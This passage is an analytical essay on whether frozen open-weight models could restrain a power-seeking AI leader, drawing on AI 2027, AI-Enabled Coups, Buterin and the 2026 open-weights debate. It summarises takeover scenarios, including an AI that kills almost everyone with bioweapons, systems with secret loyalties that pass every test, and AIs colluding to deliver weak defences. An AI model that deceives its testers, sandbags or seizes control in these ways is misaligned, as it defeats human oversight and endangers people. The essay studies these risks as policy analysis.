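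Other figures suggest such attacks are becoming more common. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used. Google's researchers also say they have no evidence of hacking campaigns that run without any human involvement.

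### Who bears the cost

Most of these victims held no power that an open model might have helped to check. Help Net Security also reports a separate campaign in which Chinese-speaking hackers used AI agents against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The hackers took over administrators' accounts three to four days after installing the agents. Those institutions have to pay for repairs and better security whether or not open models ever restrain a consolidator.

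Vapor Panda also hardly seems a check on concentrated power, since it appears to serve one of the world's strongest states. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports CrowdStrike's view that such tools let small teams attack many targets at once. This could help a small resistance group, but also a government that already employs hundreds of hackers.

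Attacks like these give governments a reason to tighten control. Udinmwen reports that by early August Washington was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Hackers would keep their copies after a ban, but law-abiding organisations would be more likely to delete theirs. The next company in Hugging Face's position might then have no model that would examine the evidence. A government could reduce the damage by letting defenders keep approved copies, but it would then decide who counts as a defender.

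Defenders of open models can point out that the July attack came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a commercial interest in saying so, since his business depends on open models. But his company was the victim of OpenAI's accident, and restricting all capable models to a few developers would not prevent another one.

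## Scenarios and expert argument about a leader far ahead

Nobody has yet tried to consolidate power with AI years ahead of everyone else's, so claims about that situation rest on argument and invented scenarios. A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but it is poor evidence about who would win, because its writer decides the outcome. How much old open-weight models would matter depends most on how large a lead each writer assumes, and writers often leave that implicit.

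### From shared research to published weights

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gave an early account of how openness might limit power. By openness he mainly meant developers promptly and continually publishing their ideas and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data. More of them can then build AI nearly as good as the best, and one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk had given a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015.

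This argument depends on continued publication, as a simple model in Bostrom's notes illustrates. In the model, building an advanced AI takes several key ideas, and each researcher has a small, constant chance of finding each one. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, then over ten years a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea, and a team of ten has about a 63 per cent chance. If only one of the ideas is unpublished, the team is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If five are unpublished, it is about 13,000 times as likely.

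Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it suggests that once publication stops, small groups have to rediscover on their own whatever the leader keeps secret.

Bostrom also points out that a developer who can stop being open at any time has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI. If the developer stops, the public is left with stale models.

He thought the political effects of openness were probably negative on balance for someone mainly concerned with human survival. In a close race, a careful leader can't pause to make its system safe, or accept a slower but safer one, without losing its lead. If some future technology favours attackers, having more independent actors also creates more chances of catastrophe. He also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same code may share the same flaw.

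Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the argument to published weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote it when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which then matched the best closed models, so he had little reason to consider open models that were far behind.

His commitment was also conditional. That same year he said on a podcast that it might not be safe to open-source AI if its capabilities changed significantly, Fortune (2025) reports. Meta has kept Muse Spark closed since April 2026, but it returned to open weights in August with a series of smaller models called Glimmer. It trained them by distillation from Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026).

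### More computing power on either side

In his essay, Zuckerberg answers fears about the misuse of open models by arguing that governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals, so they can use their own AI to keep criminals in check. Time quotes him as saying this holds "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models", a condition that an outdated model does not meet.

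Even when the condition holds, the argument favours whoever has the most computing power, whatever their aims. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to entrench their power. Zuckerberg's claim is plausible for a police force pursuing fraudsters, but applied to a consolidator, it implies that the consolidator will be able to check everyone else.

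Computing power is also unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. If those countries pooled their share and ran the same model as the Americans, they would still be outmatched by more than seven to one. If they ran a year-old frozen model with a sixteenth of the frontier's horizon, multiplying the two disadvantages would give a crude ratio of 120 to one. These figures are based on where the machines are located, however, and no single company or ministry controls all the American ones.

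Falling prices help people with a frozen model less than they might appear to. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. But hardware costs fell by only about 30 per cent a year, which alone would roughly halve running costs in two years. Much of the saving must therefore have come from elsewhere, including newer, smaller models that could do the same work. People with a frozen model would benefit from cheaper hardware and better software for running it, but not from new models.

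Gomes wants to make open models safer through the chips themselves. Chips could record what they run and limit any large job that lacks approval, under an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same mechanism would be very useful to a consolidator, because whoever controlled the approvals could stop old copies from running on new chips without finding any of the files. Holders of those copies would then depend on their old hardware for as long as it lasted, or on the international body staying independent.

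### When a lead becomes decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim about how small a decisive lead could be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he says that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months, AI might go from roughly human level to far superhuman. He thinks the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The *Doctrines* paper lists ways this could happen, including new weapons and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

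The leader's advantage depends on how much progress happens in those months. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes it 2.8 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as long. In such an explosion, an open model released six months behind the frontier would already be too weak to compete, and it would hardly matter whether newer ones followed. The difference between a lagging model and a stale one therefore matters only before the explosion begins, or if Aschenbrenner is wrong about the speed.

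*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, presents a similar view as a story. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, control passes to a single AI called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone. China's leading developer had been only about two months behind the American one at the turning point, so the fatal gap is mainly between a few top systems and all other people and machines.

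Governments can widen that gap deliberately. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the American president uses emergency economic powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing the leader. A government willing to do that to large companies could also restrict the servers that smaller groups need to run old models. Those groups might then lose the means to run their copies before any open conflict.

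In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a different kind of lead, asking how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI developer could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass every test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks.

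An old open model would do little about the first danger. If the police and army consist of loyal machines, the model a citizen has at home makes little difference. An old model might help researchers look for secret loyalties, but only if they could examine the suspect system, and a much more capable system might hide its loyalties from a weaker model.

Whether an official can have exclusive access to an AI capability depends heavily on the date of the last open release. If a model that can plan a sophisticated cyberattack is already public, no official has that ability exclusively, though the official may still have a better version. If the ability appears only after open releases stop, older open models don't give anyone else access to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical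 systems from several independent suppliers. Both measures give other people current systems without requiring developers to publish weights.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the idea that the strongest AI would win easily. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives its leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

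Defenders may be able to deter a powerful AI without being able to defeat it outright, because it might not attack if there is a high chance that the attack would partly fail. Suppose its present position is worth 80, total control is worth 100, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. A weaker party whose position is worth 30 would gain by attacking at any chance above 30 per cent. Imperfect defences therefore do most to restrain a leader whose position is already strong.

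But if the defenders' models are frozen, the leader can keep improving until its chance of success passes 80 per cent, and it loses little by waiting. If the defenders were catching up, waiting would shrink its lead, and it might have a reason to attack early.

Buterin's argument depends on others staying reasonably close to the frontier, because he writes that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets "very far ahead without anyone else at least somewhat keeping up". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI improves exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes larger, and in the worst case a single discovery puts its finder out of reach. Even the mildest scenario, exponential growth, assumes that everyone's AI keeps improving, which a frozen model does not.

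He also names three conditions for collective defence:

- Local authorities must run physical security, and they can't all be puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

The first depends mostly on politics. A town with an obsolete model and its own police force may be better placed than one with an excellent model and police who take orders from the leader.

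### Which defences could run on old models

**Biology.** Buterin suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of his estimated range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the claim holds only near the top of his range. With a tenfold cut, each patient would still infect more than one other person.

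Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. Suppose the 18-fold cut applies in some of the places where people infect each other and nothing changes in the rest. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, the measures must cover about 71 per cent of transmission to stop the disease spreading. If each patient would otherwise infect fifteen, they must cover 99 per cent.

Filters and ultraviolet lamps work without any AI, and an old model could help people install and maintain them. Fixed software could probably also handle the automatic sequencing of genetic material from the environment and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Designing a treatment for a new pathogen is much harder, especially if a stronger AI designed the pathogen to resist the treatments an old model would suggest. Buterin admits that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer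 drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), though he thinks people could defend against these too.

In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because developers will use AI to find flaws before they release their software. Part of his support is weak, since it is a trend line of falling error rates that he got from an AI research tool. His reasoning is stronger, but it requires powerful flaw-finding tools to be openly available. He says that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws. If only old models are public, that situation could last indefinitely.

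The main exception is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never letting a stranger read a certain file. A separate program checks the proof line by line. If the proof and the checker are sound, the result holds however capable the attacker is. An old model that can write such proofs therefore offers protection that does not weaken as frontier models improve.

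The proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, though, and a stronger attacker could look for mistakes in the specification, the checker or the chip. Buterin wants manufacturers to make critical hardware in ways that outsiders can verify. That would have to happen while independent manufacturers still existed.

**Information.** Buterin imagines each person having a local AI that is loyal to them and helps them resist manipulation. An old model may be good enough to check a web address or a familiar rumour, as the Taiwanese app Message Checker already does on people's phones. But to defend against a superintelligent persuader, he wants the person to have an analyser that is only "slightly less" superintelligent than the persuader, and an old model would not meet that standard.

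He suggests a more modest aim: giving good tools to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. That reduces the number of people to protect but does not make an old analyser any better. Someone would also have to supply the tools, and in *AI 2027* the only AI nearly as capable as the leader's belongs to a rival whose systems are just as untrustworthy.

People who find the scenario convincing also object that AI systems would design most new defences by 2030, and that if the best of these systems worked together, they could deliver poor versions or none at all. And a country might make its electricity grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots. Unlike new tools, an old copy made before the leader gained control can't contain anything the leader added later, so it might be useful for checking the leader's products for crude sabotage, though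 probably not subtle sabotage.

### The dispute of 2026

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights spread the gains from AI, protect customers from dependence on one supplier and avoid single points of failure, but concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Many of them would profit from these policies, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run the models.

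The letter's reasoning suggests that old models would remain useful for everyday work but less so for defending against cyberattacks. The signatories want organisations to keep frontier systems for "genuine frontier problems" and to use efficient, specialised models everywhere else. A model that is no longer updated could do much of that everyday work for years. On cyberattacks, however, the signatories say defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of the attackers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that a weaker model can be enough to investigate an attack, but a model that is no longer updated would fall further below the signatories' standard as attackers' models improve.

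They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to treat unlawful extraction from closed models separately. The legal boundary between the two would affect how much holders of an old model could improve it.

In August 2026, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warned that a handful of closed providers would hold too much power and might shape regulation to keep competitors out. It also notes that a search-and-rescue drone running its own model doesn't have to wait for a distant server or stop working when the connection fails. The drone would keep this advantage for as long as it worked, even if no new open models were released. But the commentary is about keeping a competitive market supplied with new models, and says little about what happens once that supply ends.

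In an essay the same month, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. He also argued that most other developers build AI for companies and governments, so their success would favour institutions over individuals, according to Fortune (2026). Meta is itself a large institution, and it decides which of its models individuals may download.

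Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, had gone further in early July. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make the company's AI less helpful to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

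An old copy would have a small but real use in such a case, because users could compare its answers with the hosted service's. If the service starts doing worse than the old copy on the same task, users have reason to be suspicious. The comparison can't reveal a service that is weaker than it should be but still better than the old copy.

Konwinski clearly doesn't think the weights already in circulation are enough. His remedy is a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would give independent researchers frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he admits that a commons could not match the largest private budgets. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas that the big companies overlook.

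He compares AI with the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open. The comparison works better for a commons than for old weights. An old protocol stays valuable because everyone still uses it to communicate, while a model gains much less from having many users and can lose its value when a better one appears. A commons would need continued funding, chips and cooperation from the companies it was meant to balance, and a consolidator could weaken it by withdrawing any of these.

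Bostrom's point about pausing is still the strongest argument against all these proposals. A well-funded group close behind the leader makes domination harder, but it also makes it harder for a responsible leader to slow down. Old models hardly affect either. A leader two years ahead of every public model can pause for six months to make its system safe without worrying about those models, but for the same reason they would do little to restrain it.

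### Exercises and forecasts

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems, and a referee decides what happens after each move. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, according to its authors' summary, which a forum user called Manuel reposted. No published exercise or forecast appears to isolate how much leverage weaker actors would get from old open-weight models.

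A fairly simple version of such an exercise could compare two sets of games. In one, the weaker teams would have a fixed amount of hardware and a model frozen two years earlier. In the other, they would have the same hardware but no advanced model. The organisers would then compare how often the weaker teams kept their independence, and for how long. A third set, with a model that stayed six months behind the leader, would separate the effect of trailing the leader from the effect of having a model that is never updated.

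If the old model raised a team's chance of staying independent from 20 to 40 per cent, the organisers would need about 80 games with the model and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Running that many would be hard, because a typical exercise takes hours and needs experienced players, and a handful of games could easily miss an effect of that size.

Refereeing is a harder problem, because when a team uses its old model to attack the leader's network, the referee has to decide whether the attack works, which is what the exercise is supposed to find out. Measured success rates would be better than the referee's intuition. Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated company network in one of ten runs, and that rate could be a starting point for an undefended target. The referee would still have to guess the rate for a network that a much stronger AI had spent two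 years securing.
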